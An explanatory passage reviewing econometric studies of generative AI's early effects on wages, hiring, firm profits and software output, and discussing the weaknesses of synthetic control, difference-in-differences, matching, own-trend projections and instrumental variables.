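Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2024), in *Assessing Early Labor Market Effects of Generative AI*, applied synthetic difference-in-differences to monthly tax records covering every wage earner in Finland. They compared the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI with the tenth least exposed, 92 occupations in all. The data cover the 47 months before ChatGPT's release and the 21 months after, ending in August 2024.

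Wages in the most exposed occupations rose by €78 a month relative to the baseline, about 2% of the average wage, with a 95% range of roughly €30 to €127. Employment rose by 12 workers per occupation, but the range runs from −90 to +113, so the study detected no effect on jobs.

The most and least exposed occupations involve very different work, so Kauhanen and Rouvinen also compared more and less exposed occupations within two broad groups. The wage estimate fell to €32 for professionals and €38 for technicians, and only the estimate for technicians was even marginally significant. One explanation is that the closer comparison removed differences unrelated to AI. But occupations within a group also differ less in exposure, so we would expect a smaller gap even if AI did raise wages.

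The wage gain then disappeared. With two years of data after ChatGPT, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2025), in *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI*, found no statistically significant change in either wages or employment. The obvious difference between the two versions is the longer follow-up, but three extra months are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The method gives every month after the event equal weight. If the standard error had stayed the same, the average gain would have had to fall below about €49 to lose significance, which requires wages in the new months to be about €158 below the baseline:

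(21 × 78 + 3 × (−158)) / 24 ≈ 49

A swing of that size is implausible, so the weights, the data or the precision of the estimate probably changed as well. Seasonal variation may have contributed, because the first version included September to November only once after ChatGPT's release, and the record includes all taxable earnings, which can vary over the year. Whatever the reason, the €78 estimate is weak evidence that AI raised Finnish wages.

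### Earnings and unemployment in the United States

Economists ran a similar analysis for US occupations in September 2025, using monthly household survey data that start in January 2010. They counted the more exposed half of occupations as affected, and found the following average changes after ChatGPT's release:

| | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
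| Weekly earnings, in January 2010 dollars | +$96 | +$89 |
| Unemployment rate, in percentage points | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The unemployment estimates show why time weights can matter. In 2010 the United States was just coming out of a deep recession that had hit construction and factory workers much harder than office workers. Unemployment therefore had further to fall in construction and factory jobs, which are less exposed to AI. Ordinary difference-in-differences averages over all the years since 2010, so it probably counts part of this recovery as a relative increase in unemployment among exposed workers. Giving more weight to comparable periods and occupations removes most of the apparent effect.

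The earnings estimate hardly changes, but it is too large to be a plausible effect of AI. A gain of $89 a week is about $4,600 a year in 2010 dollars. Even for mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues' inputs imply an economy-wide productivity gain of less than 0.4%. Azar and colleagues found a relative fall in exposed workers' wages over a similar period, using different data and a narrower set of industries. Average pay can also rise if employers hire fewer low-paid beginners, but beginners are too small a share of the workforce to explain much of the $89.

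### Banks that mention AI

Researchers who study companies often have to guess when each one adopted AI. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) dates adoption at each US bank from the first quarter of 2023 in which its regulatory filings mention any keyword on a list. Banks that never mention one serve as donors. On this basis, adoption lowered return on equity (yearly profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) by 4.3 percentage points and return on assets by 0.46 points. The averages in the data are 10.8% and 1.2%, so AI would have eliminated about two-fifths of these banks' profitability.

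Kikuchi attributes the decline to the cost of introducing AI, but the keywords are a poor way to date adoption. They include "digital transformation", "robo-advisor" and "algorithmic trading", which banks were using long before generative AI. A bank may also mention AI only as a risk, or its staff may use AI for a year before it appears in the filings. Errors like these usually shrink the estimated effect by mixing affected and unaffected periods. But if managers start to talk about new technology when profits are falling, the keywords will pick out banks that were already in trouble, and the estimate will be too negative.

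The quarterly results suggest that this happened. Adopting banks were already doing worse than their baseline before the first mention, and the gap was widening. Return on assets was 0.10 points below the baseline in the preceding quarter and 0.30 points above it in the quarter of the mention. A new cost would lower returns, but they rose 0.4 points relative to the baseline in three months, which is also hard to reconcile with an average effect of −0.46. Kikuchi interprets the earlier decline as preparatory spending, but if that is right, the effects of AI began before the adoption date and the match covers the wrong period.

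Only 10 adopting banks and 36 donors were left in this part of the study, which started with 809. The event date also falls in the same quarter as a banking crisis. Several US banks failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose, and the crisis hurt some business models much more than others. Kikuchi found no significant effect after moving the adoption date to early 2020 or assigning adoption at random, but neither test can separate the effect of AI from that of the crisis.

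### When AI also reaches the donors

All of these studies assume that AI left the donors alone. If it didn't, even a mix that would have matched perfectly without AI gives:

estimate = effect on the affected unit − weighted average effect on its donors

In the example, the estimated effect on claims handlers was a loss of 6,000 jobs. If AI also eliminated 2,000 jobs for electricians and 1,000 for cooks, the mix would have been 1,600 jobs higher without AI, so the true effect on claims handlers is a loss of 7,600 jobs. If data center construction instead created 5,000 jobs for electricians, the mix would have been 3,000 jobs lower without AI, so the true effect is a loss of 3,000 jobs, half the estimate.

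This donor contamination can be worse with synthetic control than with a simple average, because the occupations that match an office job's past most closely are often other office jobs. Suppose AI lowers employment in proportion to an occupation's exposure score, by 10% at a score of 1 and 7% at 0.7. For the occupation at 0.7, donors with an average score of 0.2 give an estimate of −5%. Donors with an average of 0.5 give −2%, a larger error, even if they matched the occupation more closely before ChatGPT. In the US study, which divides occupations at the median, a donor just below it is almost as exposed as an affected occupation just above it.

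The bank study's own results suggest contamination. Using a separate model, the paper estimates that when one bank adopts AI, similar banks become more profitable, and that these spillovers account for more than 80% of AI's total effect. If so, adoption also raised profits at the donor banks, which makes the adopters look worse by comparison.

Abadie recommends leaving out donors that the event may have affected, or at least working out the direction of the error. If reunification drew investment away from Austria, for example, the mix for West Germany is too low and the estimated loss is too small. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) gives a procedure for finding affected donors and calculating how wrong the estimate could be if the selection is mistaken.

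Such corrections work best when the event affects few donors. *Bayesian Spatial Synthetic Control in Python* estimates the effect of California's cigarette tax with a model that allows for spillovers between states. It estimates that the tax reduced sales by 16.9 packs per person in California and by 5.5 in neighboring Nevada, where the spillover was 11 times the next largest. Most states are far enough from California to remain useful donors, but removing every donor that uses AI would leave almost none.

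### Why a whole economy has no clean donors

A synthetic United States would have to be built from "donor" countries that resemble the US but have not been affected by AI. People in the most natural donors, such as Canada, Britain, Germany and Japan, could use ChatGPT from the start. If AI raised GDP by 1.5% in the US and 1% in the donor countries, synthetic control would give an effect of 0.5%. If the donors gained 2%, it would give −0.5%, even though AI had made every country richer. The estimate leaves out the effect shared by all the countries (the missing intercept), as comparisons between occupations also do.

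Trade and finance may carry AI's effects to countries that barely use it. Taiwan and Mexico sell chips and servers to US data centers, so the AI boom raises their GDP. Higher US interest rates can reduce investment in countries that borrow in dollars. These effects have opposite signs, so a researcher can't be sure whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Drawing on the countries where people use AI least creates another problem, because they are mostly poor and their growth depends on different things, such as commodity prices and catching up with existing technology. Abadie limited the pool for West Germany to rich countries for this reason. A constant gap can account for the United States being richer, but not for its economy responding differently to new shocks.

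### Countries without official access to ChatGPT

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, used 27 countries without access as donors for 120 countries that had it from the start. They measured activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The estimated effects of access, per 100,000 people, were:

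| | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | +899 | +595 (not significant) | +646 |
| Software projects | +1,657 | +465 (not significant) | +205 (not significant) |
| Developers | +579 | +14 (not significant) | +52 (not significant) |

Estimates of ChatGPT's effect on software development depend heavily on the baseline. With difference-in-differences, ChatGPT appears to have brought in hundreds of additional developers per 100,000 people, but that effect shrinks by more than 90% when the donors must match the earlier trend. Only the increase in code uploads remains with synthetic difference-in-differences.

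Even this increase is suspiciously large, at 87% of the baseline average of 742 uploads. This may be partly because the study measures absolute numbers instead of percentages. If uploads grow by 20% everywhere, a country with 1,000 gains 200 and a country with 100 gains 20, so countries with more programmers show larger increases even if AI has no effect. Donor weights can correct for this only if some restricted countries were growing as fast in absolute terms. The Finnish and US wage estimates have a milder version of the same problem, since they are in euros and dollars. War and sanctions also disrupted Russia's software industry in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

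People in the restricted countries used ChatGPT too. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a classifier to recognize research abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, which use words like "delve" unusually often. By August 2023, it flagged about 22% of preprints (papers posted online before publication) from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. People in restricted countries could buy accounts and foreign phone numbers, or connect through intermediaries.

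Demand could explain the higher figure for China, because ChatGPT is especially useful to scientists who have to write in a foreign language. But when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, use was still higher in the restricted ones. They found no significant difference in use between restricted and other countries in the first two months after ChatGPT's release.

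Scientists may have been more determined than most workers to get around the restrictions, and polishing abstracts is only one use of AI, so the restrictions may have been more effective in other jobs. But without evidence that they were, Quispe and Grijalba's result is hard to interpret. If programmers in restricted countries used ChatGPT as much as programmers elsewhere, ChatGPT can't explain why uploads grew faster in unrestricted countries.

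Restricted countries can still help estimate what easier access did in the first months, for outcomes that respond quickly, such as code uploads. Temporary bans are more informative because the same country loses and regains access within weeks. Restricted countries are much less useful for later years and for slower outcomes, such as GDP or total employment. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the Chinese public on August 31, 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, so a comparison with China after that date mostly compares two economies that both have AI.

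## Natural experiments from rollouts and changes in access

When a company gives its staff an AI tool in stages, the employees still waiting for it form a comparison group. They do the same job for the same employer in the same month, so their output approximates what the others would have produced without the tool. This is a staggered rollout, one kind of natural experiment. Researchers have also used product launches, a national ban and service outages, which give people AI or take it away at a time they didn't choose. In each case, the quality of the baseline depends mainly on why some people had access when others didn't.

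### Customer support agents waiting for training

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) was an early model for this research. It studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a business software company. The company gave some of the agents an AI assistant that suggested replies. Most of them got it in late 2020 and early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

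The pace of the rollout depended on training. Every agent had to attend a three-hour session, and only two employees of the AI supplier could teach it, alongside their other work. The company had also budgeted for a limited number of users. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting customer service. About 5% of a typical team had the assistant in October 2020, and about 70% did by January 2021.

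Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never received it. This gap of 0.8 overstates the effect of AI, because the agents who received the assistant were resolving 2.0 an hour before they got it. Comparing agents with their own earlier records, and adjusting for the calendar month and time in the job, reduces the estimate to 0.30 chats an hour, or 15%.

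Managers decided who trained first, so they could have favored agents who were about to improve anyway. To test this, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond predicted each agent's start date from the date the first person on their team got access. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 chats an hour, so favoritism probably doesn't explain the result. Spillovers were probably small, since agents worked alone and didn't directly affect each other's work. The study has no data on wages or on how many agents the company needed, so it doesn't measure the effect on employment.

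### Why growing effects mislead ordinary regressions

For years, economists usually analyzed staggered rollouts with the same kind of regression as in the exposure studies, but with workers in place of occupations and β as the estimated effect of having AI. β is a good estimate if the effect is the same for everyone and stays constant over time. If the effect grows with use, β can be badly wrong, because the regression also uses workers who already have AI as a baseline for those who get it later.

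Suppose that two teams would each produce 100 units every month without AI. AI raises a team's output by 10 units in its first month of use and by 30 in its second:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 100 | 110 (with AI) | 130 (with AI) |
| Late team | 100 | 100 | 110 (with AI) |

The regression averages two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, the early team gains 10 and the late team gains nothing, which correctly gives +10. Between months 2 and 3, the late team gains 10 from getting AI, but the early team gains 20 from getting better at using it, which gives −10:

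β = ½ × 10 + ½ × (10 − 20) = 0

AI raised output every time a team used it, by an average of 16.7 units, yet the regression estimate, β, is zero. If the gain in the second month of use had been 40 instead of 30, β would have been −5.

Newer estimators use only units without AI as the baseline, so they need some units to still be without it in each month they measure. One of them, the imputation estimator of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, estimates worker and month effects from observations without AI, uses them to predict what each AI user would have produced without it, and averages the differences between actual and predicted output. In the example, it gives the correct answer of 10 for month 2 but no answer for month 3, when both teams have AI. If a third team had still been without AI in month 3 and had produced 100, the method would have found the gains of 30 and 10.

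Another method, by Sun and Abraham, estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters at each point after adoption and averages them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond tried this method and three other new ones, and all four gave results similar to those of the ordinary regression. That makes sense because the agents' gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed about the same. The choice of estimator matters more for tools that take people a long time to learn or that keep improving.

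### Coding agents and the wait for review

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses the staggered adoption of AI by 718 companies. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. In a post about the same data, Chen and Stratton dated a company's adoption from its first business license for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two AI coding tools.

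They estimate separate effects for coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, and for agents, which can complete long tasks with little supervision:

| | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks completed and in use | small gain (not significant) | small gain (not significant), at most 12% |

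Agents clearly increased the amount of code, but had a much smaller effect on finished software. Chen and Stratton attribute this to code review, in which other engineers check a change before the company uses it. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton found no sign that engineers were taking on bigger tasks, which could also have kept the number of completed tasks flat. They checked this by using a machine learning model to predict how long each task should take.

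Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that only part of the coding gain reached software releases. The number of new apps in four app marketplaces rose moderately, but total use of apps didn't. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, suppose that coding by AI and review by people are equally important. An elasticity of 0.25 then implies:

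output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 30% and review capacity stays the same, output rises by 11%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Chen and Stratton can rule out a gain of 12%, but not one of 11%, which would be valuable to most companies. Their result therefore shows that output grew much less than code did, but output may still have grown. Companies may also find faster ways to review code, which would make the long-run gain larger.

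The weakest part of the design is that companies chose when to adopt. Chen and Stratton argue that legal approval, security checks and pilots take longer at some companies than others for reasons unrelated to growth. Those delays could explain why two companies that wanted AI at the same time got it months apart, but not why some companies wanted it earlier than others. This choice of timing is a bigger problem for estimating effects on employment, which follows a company's growth, than for estimating changes in how its engineers write code.

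Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. For agents, their data rule out a decline of more than 2.9% in companies' total employment, but are compatible with a decline of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers.

### Contract dates set before the product existed

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, follow 5,414 companies that were already paying GitHub to store and manage their code when it launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. To avoid relying on when companies chose to buy Copilot, they use the date of each company's regular contract review with GitHub, as it stood on the calendar in December 2022, before any of them could do so. Buying it was easier at a review because the company's lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers were already meeting to discuss GitHub.

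A year after the scheduled review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. If the review affected hiring only by getting some companies to buy Copilot, those companies must account for the whole decline. Dividing the change in hiring, on a logarithmic scale, by the change in adoption gives their average response:

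−0.079 / 0.20 ≈ −0.40, or a fall of about 33%

Raymond and Dillon estimate from quarterly data that technical hiring fell by 29%, from 55 hires a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change.

The main risk is that contract reviews coincide with budget decisions that would affect hiring anyway. But reviews before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. Companies with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales staff had signed up the biggest customers early in the year. The results don't change when large and small companies are allowed to follow different trends.

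Using companies still waiting for a review as the baseline also removes the effect of the general slump in technology hiring. That slump lowered monthly hiring rates from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024, even at companies that never bought Copilot.

The decline in hiring is compatible with Chen and Stratton's employment results. The average company in Raymond and Dillon's sample has about 1,040 technical workers, so 16 fewer hires a quarter is about 1.5% of them. Four such quarters would reduce the technical workforce by around 6%, well within the 13.8% reduction that Chen and Stratton can't rule out. Raymond and Dillon found no change in layoffs and resignations or in total technical employment during the first year.

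### Freelancers and petition writers

The timing of ChatGPT's release was largely independent of conditions in the market for freelance writing. But almost everyone got access on the same day, so researchers can't use people who were still waiting as a baseline. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) instead compares occupations on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers for short projects. In the months after the release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less than they would have if they had kept pace with freelancers in less affected occupations. Freelancers in the study earned an average of about $200 a month on the site, so a 5.2% loss is about $10 a month.

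The researchers repeated the comparison for designers and artists after the release of the image models DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, and found declines of 2.1% in jobs and 5.2% in earnings. The models came out between April and July 2022, so a shock to writers the following winter can't explain both results. This makes AI a more likely cause, but the data start in January 2022, which leaves only three months to check whether designers were already falling behind before DALL-E 2.

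Hui and colleagues may be underestimating the losses. They collected their data from profiles that were active in April 2023, so writers who had already closed their accounts are missing. Freelancers in the comparison group may also have lost work to ChatGPT. But the study counts only work on Upwork, so it may overstate the losses if some writers replaced lost jobs elsewhere. Clients on the site can change whom they hire within days, so five months may be long enough to see an initial response, but not to see how many writers eventually move to other work.

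In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) use eleven weeks in late 2023 when users of the petition website Change.org in the United States, Britain and Canada had a new AI writing tool and users in Australia didn't. They estimate that more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool used it. The median petition became 54 words (49%) longer, and petitions became 23% more similar to one another. Independent raters thought the writing was better, but the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% range −6.4 to +1.3).

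Change.org chose the order in which countries got the tool, but petitions in Australia had followed similar trends to those elsewhere before the launch. The researchers exclude the 26 weeks before the launch, when the company was testing the tool, so the trends have to stay parallel for more than eight months in total. People in all four countries could also copy a petition from ChatGPT, so the baseline is a website without a built-in writing tool. That baseline was closer to a no-AI economy in October 2023 than it would be today. Petitions may compete for the same readers. If so, a writer who is the only one using AI could gain comments even though giving AI to every writer does little for the average petition.

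### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on March 31, 2023, and OpenAI restored access four weeks later. The regulator wasn't reacting to how much code Italians were writing, so the timing was nearly ideal for studying ChatGPT's effect on programmers. But two studies of GitHub activity reached different conclusions.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after. On a typical day, 23% of them produced something. The ban changed this share by an estimated +0.6 percentage points (95% interval −0.9 to +2.1), so they found no statistically significant overall effect. Among programmers with newer accounts, the share rose by about 2 points (marginally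 significant), and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Inexperienced programmers may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, or they may have found it distracting.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the ban. They argue that four days are too few to see the effect, because software projects take weeks of design, coding and testing. That may be right, but the two studies also measure different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure is whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues count how much each user did in a week. A programmer who went from six changes a day to five would count as less productive only in the longer study.

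Bonabi and colleagues also report that restoring access increased knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. But their regression compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had access in both periods, so access alone can't explain the increase. It could come from people catching up on postponed work, publicity that attracted new users to ChatGPT, or something unrelated.

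Italians could also get around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and use of the anonymous network Tor both jumped within days. GitHub Copilot remained available. The studies therefore estimate the effect of making one AI product harder to access, which is probably smaller than the effect of having no AI.

Estimates based on share prices are much larger. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% of their market value during the ban relative to less exposed ones. Four weeks without ChatGPT can't justify a loss that large. If a company is worth 20 years of profits, losing an entire month's profit reduces its value by only 0.4%. Investors may have feared a permanent ban or stricter regulation of AI in general, or other news may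 have affected the same companies. If the decline did reflect AI, it measured investors' long-run expectations, not the companies' losses so far.

### What an outage leaves in place

Service outages last minutes or hours, which leaves users little time to find an alternative. Their timing is usually independent of what users are doing, except when heavy demand causes the crash. Singapore Management University reports that stock trading fell by roughly 10% of its average volume during ChatGPT outages. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that trading by retail investors fell by 5.6%. Both results suggest that investors were using ChatGPT, but some may have only delayed their orders until it was back, so the effect over a whole week could be much smaller.

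Outages are a poor guide to the long-run effect of AI because they leave in place the changes people and companies made while they had it. Suppose a company reduces its support staff from 100 to 80 after adopting AI. During an outage, customers wait much longer than they would have if the company had never adopted AI and still had 100 agents. The outage therefore makes AI look more valuable than it is.

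Changes in workers' skills can bias outage-based estimates in either direction. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), which uses ChatGPT outages to study students, found that using ChatGPT raised their grades on the current question, while past use slightly lowered them. If relying on AI weakens people's skills, they do worse in an outage than if they had never used AI, so the estimate overstates AI's benefit.

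In the customer support study, the bias went the other way, and an analyst who used outages as the no-AI baseline would have concluded that the assistant saved no time. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that chats were 10 to 15% shorter than before the rollout when the assistant was working, and 15 to 25% shorter when it was down. The outage estimates are imprecise because serious failures were rare, and the chats during outages may have differed from usual ones. But the improvement during outages was small for agents who had used the assistant for only a month, larger after three months, and concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions most closely, which suggests that they had learned from it.

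## Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Companies usually decide for themselves when to adopt AI, so most research on firms compares those that chose to adopt it with those that didn't. These studies measure adoption directly, but their main weakness is selection, because companies that choose AI often differed from the rest before they adopted it.

Firms that adopt AI can differ substantially from firms that do not. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a US company that processes card payments and bills for businesses, to compare 5,633 customers that started paying for AI with 15,926 that never did. Adopters had a median of 47 employees and median growth of 6.0% in the year before they adopted, compared with 27 employees and 1.6% for the others. Venture capital investors had funded 34% of the adopters and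 10% of the rest. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that larger firms in Denmark were also more likely to adopt, as were firms with better digital infrastructure.

If adopters would have kept growing faster anyway, a simple comparison overstates AI's effect on growth. It can also understate AI's effect, as Raymond and Dillon found when they tried simple comparisons before using contract dates. The companies that later bought GitHub Copilot had hired unusually many technical workers in 2021 and slowed their hiring in 2022, before the business version went on sale. Comparing these companies with non-buyers before and after ChatGPT's release gives a 10.1% fall in technical hiring but a 6.7% rise in the number of technical workers, so the same companies and dates could support opposite conclusions about AI's effect on employment.

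After a hiring boom ends, a company can have lower hiring and higher average headcount than it had during the boom, even if AI affected neither. Suppose a company starts with 100 programmers, then hires 30 and loses 20 in a boom year. Every year after that, it hires 20 and loses 20. Its hiring has fallen by a third, and its average headcount has risen from about 105 to 110.

### Matching adopters with similar firms

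In matching, researchers pair each adopter with a non-adopter that looked similar before the adoption. Rice and Guerrini (2026) apply this method to listed companies around the world in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*. They used a language model to search transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, for evidence that the company was using AI. A company counts as an adopter once two calls in a row contain such evidence.

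Rice and Guerrini then use 15 characteristics, including size, recent growth, profit margins and debt, to estimate each company's probability of adopting, called its propensity score. They pair each adopter with the company in the same sector and quarter whose score is closest among those that never adopted. Adopters' employment (on a log scale) was 0.51 standard deviations higher than other companies' before matching and 0.01 higher after. The matched sample contains 1,296 of the 2,756 adopters, so the results describe fewer than half of them.

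In the three years after adoption, employment grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly at adopters than at their matches. The shortfall is 0.7 points since ChatGPT's release and a statistically insignificant 0.3 points before it. Rice and Guerrini take the larger recent shortfall as a sign that AI has started to replace labor, but the two estimates differ by less than the standard error of the difference (about 0.5 points if they are independent), so the employment data don't show a change. The revenue data are better evidence of a change, because adopters' revenue grew 1.8 points a year more slowly than their matches' before ChatGPT and 0.7 points faster afterwards.

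Matching can only remove differences that appear in the data. A company that plans to cut staff has a good reason to tell investors about AI, and its accounts may look like those of a company with no such plan. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that observable characteristics explain 1.3% of the variation in whether Danish employers encourage workers in the same occupation to use chatbots. Good matches are therefore easy to find, because similar firms made different choices, but researchers can't see most of the reasons for those choices.

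Some adjustments remove part of AI's effect, as controlling for college share may do in comparisons of occupations. A European Central Bank comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't, described in Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026), adjusts for firms' size and age and for changes in investment, turnover and profitability. If AI helps a company sell more and the company hires people to meet the demand, adjusting for turnover hides that hiring.

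### Projecting each firm's earlier path

A firm's own past can serve as the baseline instead. Economists at Denmark's central bank published the most detailed study of this kind in September 2026. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) combines an official survey of firms' technology use with tax records of every wage payment in the country. Denmark kept asking firms about AI in 2022, when the EU's common survey dropped the question, so the economists can identify firms that first used AI in 2023.

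For each firm, they estimate the path that employment followed in 2021 and 2022 and extend it to late 2025. They then calculate how far actual employment departs from the path, and compare adopters' departures with those of non-adopters in the same detailed industry:

departure = log(actual employment) − log(employment projected from 2021–2022)

estimate = average departure of adopters − average departure of non-adopters

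Suppose an adopter was on course to grow from 50 employees to 60 but reaches only 52, 13% below its path. A non-adopter was on course to grow from 40 to 42 and reaches 41, or 2% below. The estimate is a decline of about 11%, although both firms grew.

Adopters' employment was an estimated 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. It ended about 15% below trend at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees and stayed on trend at larger ones. The smaller firms hired fewer people but didn't lay off more, so the number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell far below trend. In the occupations most exposed to AI, adopters' employment was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages didn't change.

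Bonin and colleagues also find that AI-exposed industries lost employment relative to others, but that only about a quarter of the difference came from adopters falling behind other firms in their industry. The other three quarters arose because exposed industries contained more firms that were shrinking whether or not they had adopted AI. Comparing industries by exposure and attributing the whole gap to AI would therefore give an effect about four times as large as the part linked to adoption. Some of the remaining three quarters could still be due to AI, for instance if non-adopters lost customers to rivals that used it.

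Denmark's central bank found no clear effect on total employment. Signe Krogstrup, one of its governors, said this suggested that people who might have joined the adopting firms had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

Bonin and colleagues think that a firm's use of AI and its hiring probably both follow from a broader strategy, and they explicitly do not claim that AI caused the decline at adopting firms. The owner of an accounting firm, for example, might decide to stop expanding and, as part of that decision, buy AI tools. Employment would then fall below its earlier trend after adoption, even if the owner would have hired just as few people without AI.

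### Two years of history and a three-year projection

The Danish study projects almost three years ahead from only two years of data, so a temporary boom could distort its baseline, just as the pandemic distorts productivity trends. Suppose that AI has no effect on employment. Adopters grow by 6% in 2021 because of a temporary boom and by 2% a year from 2022, while non-adopters grow by 2% throughout. A straight line through adopters' employment in 2021 and 2022 rises by about 4% a year, so adopters then fall another 2% below their projected path each year. The apparent effect of AI is −4% after two years and almost −6% by the end of 2025.

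The usual check for pre-trends would barely reveal this error. Because the trend line is the best fit to the 2021 and 2022 data, departures from it in those years must average zero and can't slope up or down. In the example, they never exceed about 1%. Bonin and colleagues report that adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically before 2023. This is evidence against a large bend in adopters' employment during those two years, but it can't show that the trend would have continued.

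An own-trend baseline assumes that unusually fast-growing firms would have kept growing that fast. In the Ramp data, the median adopter had been growing 4.4 percentage points a year faster than the median non-adopter. If the Danish adopters had a similar lead that would have disappeared at the start of 2023 without AI, they would have been about 13% below their projected path by late 2025, or about 6% below if only half the lead had disappeared.

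Even if no boom distorts the trend, unpredictable shocks can affect adopters as a group. Let s be the typical size of such a shock in one year, relative to non-adopters. If the shocks are independent and permanent, a trend estimated over T years and projected for h years has a standard error of about:

s × √(h + h²/T)

With two years of history and a projection of 2.9 years, the standard error is 2.7 × s. If s is 2%, that is about 5%, so a gap of 11% would be unusual but 6% wouldn't be. Estimating the trend over eight years would reduce the standard error to 4%, but those years would include the pandemic. Ordinary confidence intervals leave out most of this uncertainty because they treat each firm's shocks as independent of other firms'.

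The results give some evidence that the slope isn't the whole explanation. A fixed slope error large enough to produce a gap of 6% after two years would produce a gap of about 9% by late 2025, less than the 11% that Bonin and colleagues found. The concentration in exposed occupations is also consistent with an effect of AI. But the 2021 boom could have been strongest in the same occupations, since they include a lot of technical and office work.

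The estimate also changes with the method. *Prompting Change* (2026), a June presentation by the same economists, reported a decline of about 8% after two years, compared with 6% in September. When they gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters before 2023, the decline was about 14%. These estimates are all negative, but they vary too much for the 6% to be a precise measurement.

Bonin and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the data most adoption studies use. The confidence range ran from about −8% to +5%, so they could not have distinguished a 6% decline from no effect. Two years of annual accounts give only two points for estimating a firm's trend, while monthly wage records give 24. The more frequent data make the estimated slope less noisy, but all 24 months come from the same recovery. The Danish study is therefore good evidence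 that small adopters hired less than their recent trend implied, but weaker evidence of how many people they would have hired without AI.

### Looking for adoption that has nothing to do with prospects

An instrument is something that makes adoption more likely but affects employment only through adoption. The contract dates in Raymond and Dillon's study are one example. Good instruments are hard to find because most things that encourage a company to buy AI also affect its business in other ways.

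Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), study more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States. They use the adoption rate of comparable American firms as an instrument for adoption in the European Union, because an Italian machine maker's plans, for example, can't have caused American machine makers to adopt AI. They estimate that AI adoption raises labor productivity by 4% and find no adverse effect on employment.

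However, this instrument can still give a biased estimate. A high adoption rate in the United States identifies the kinds of firms that find AI useful, much as an exposure score does for occupations. If demand for those firms' products was rising in both the United States and Europe for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimated effect of AI includes the resulting growth.

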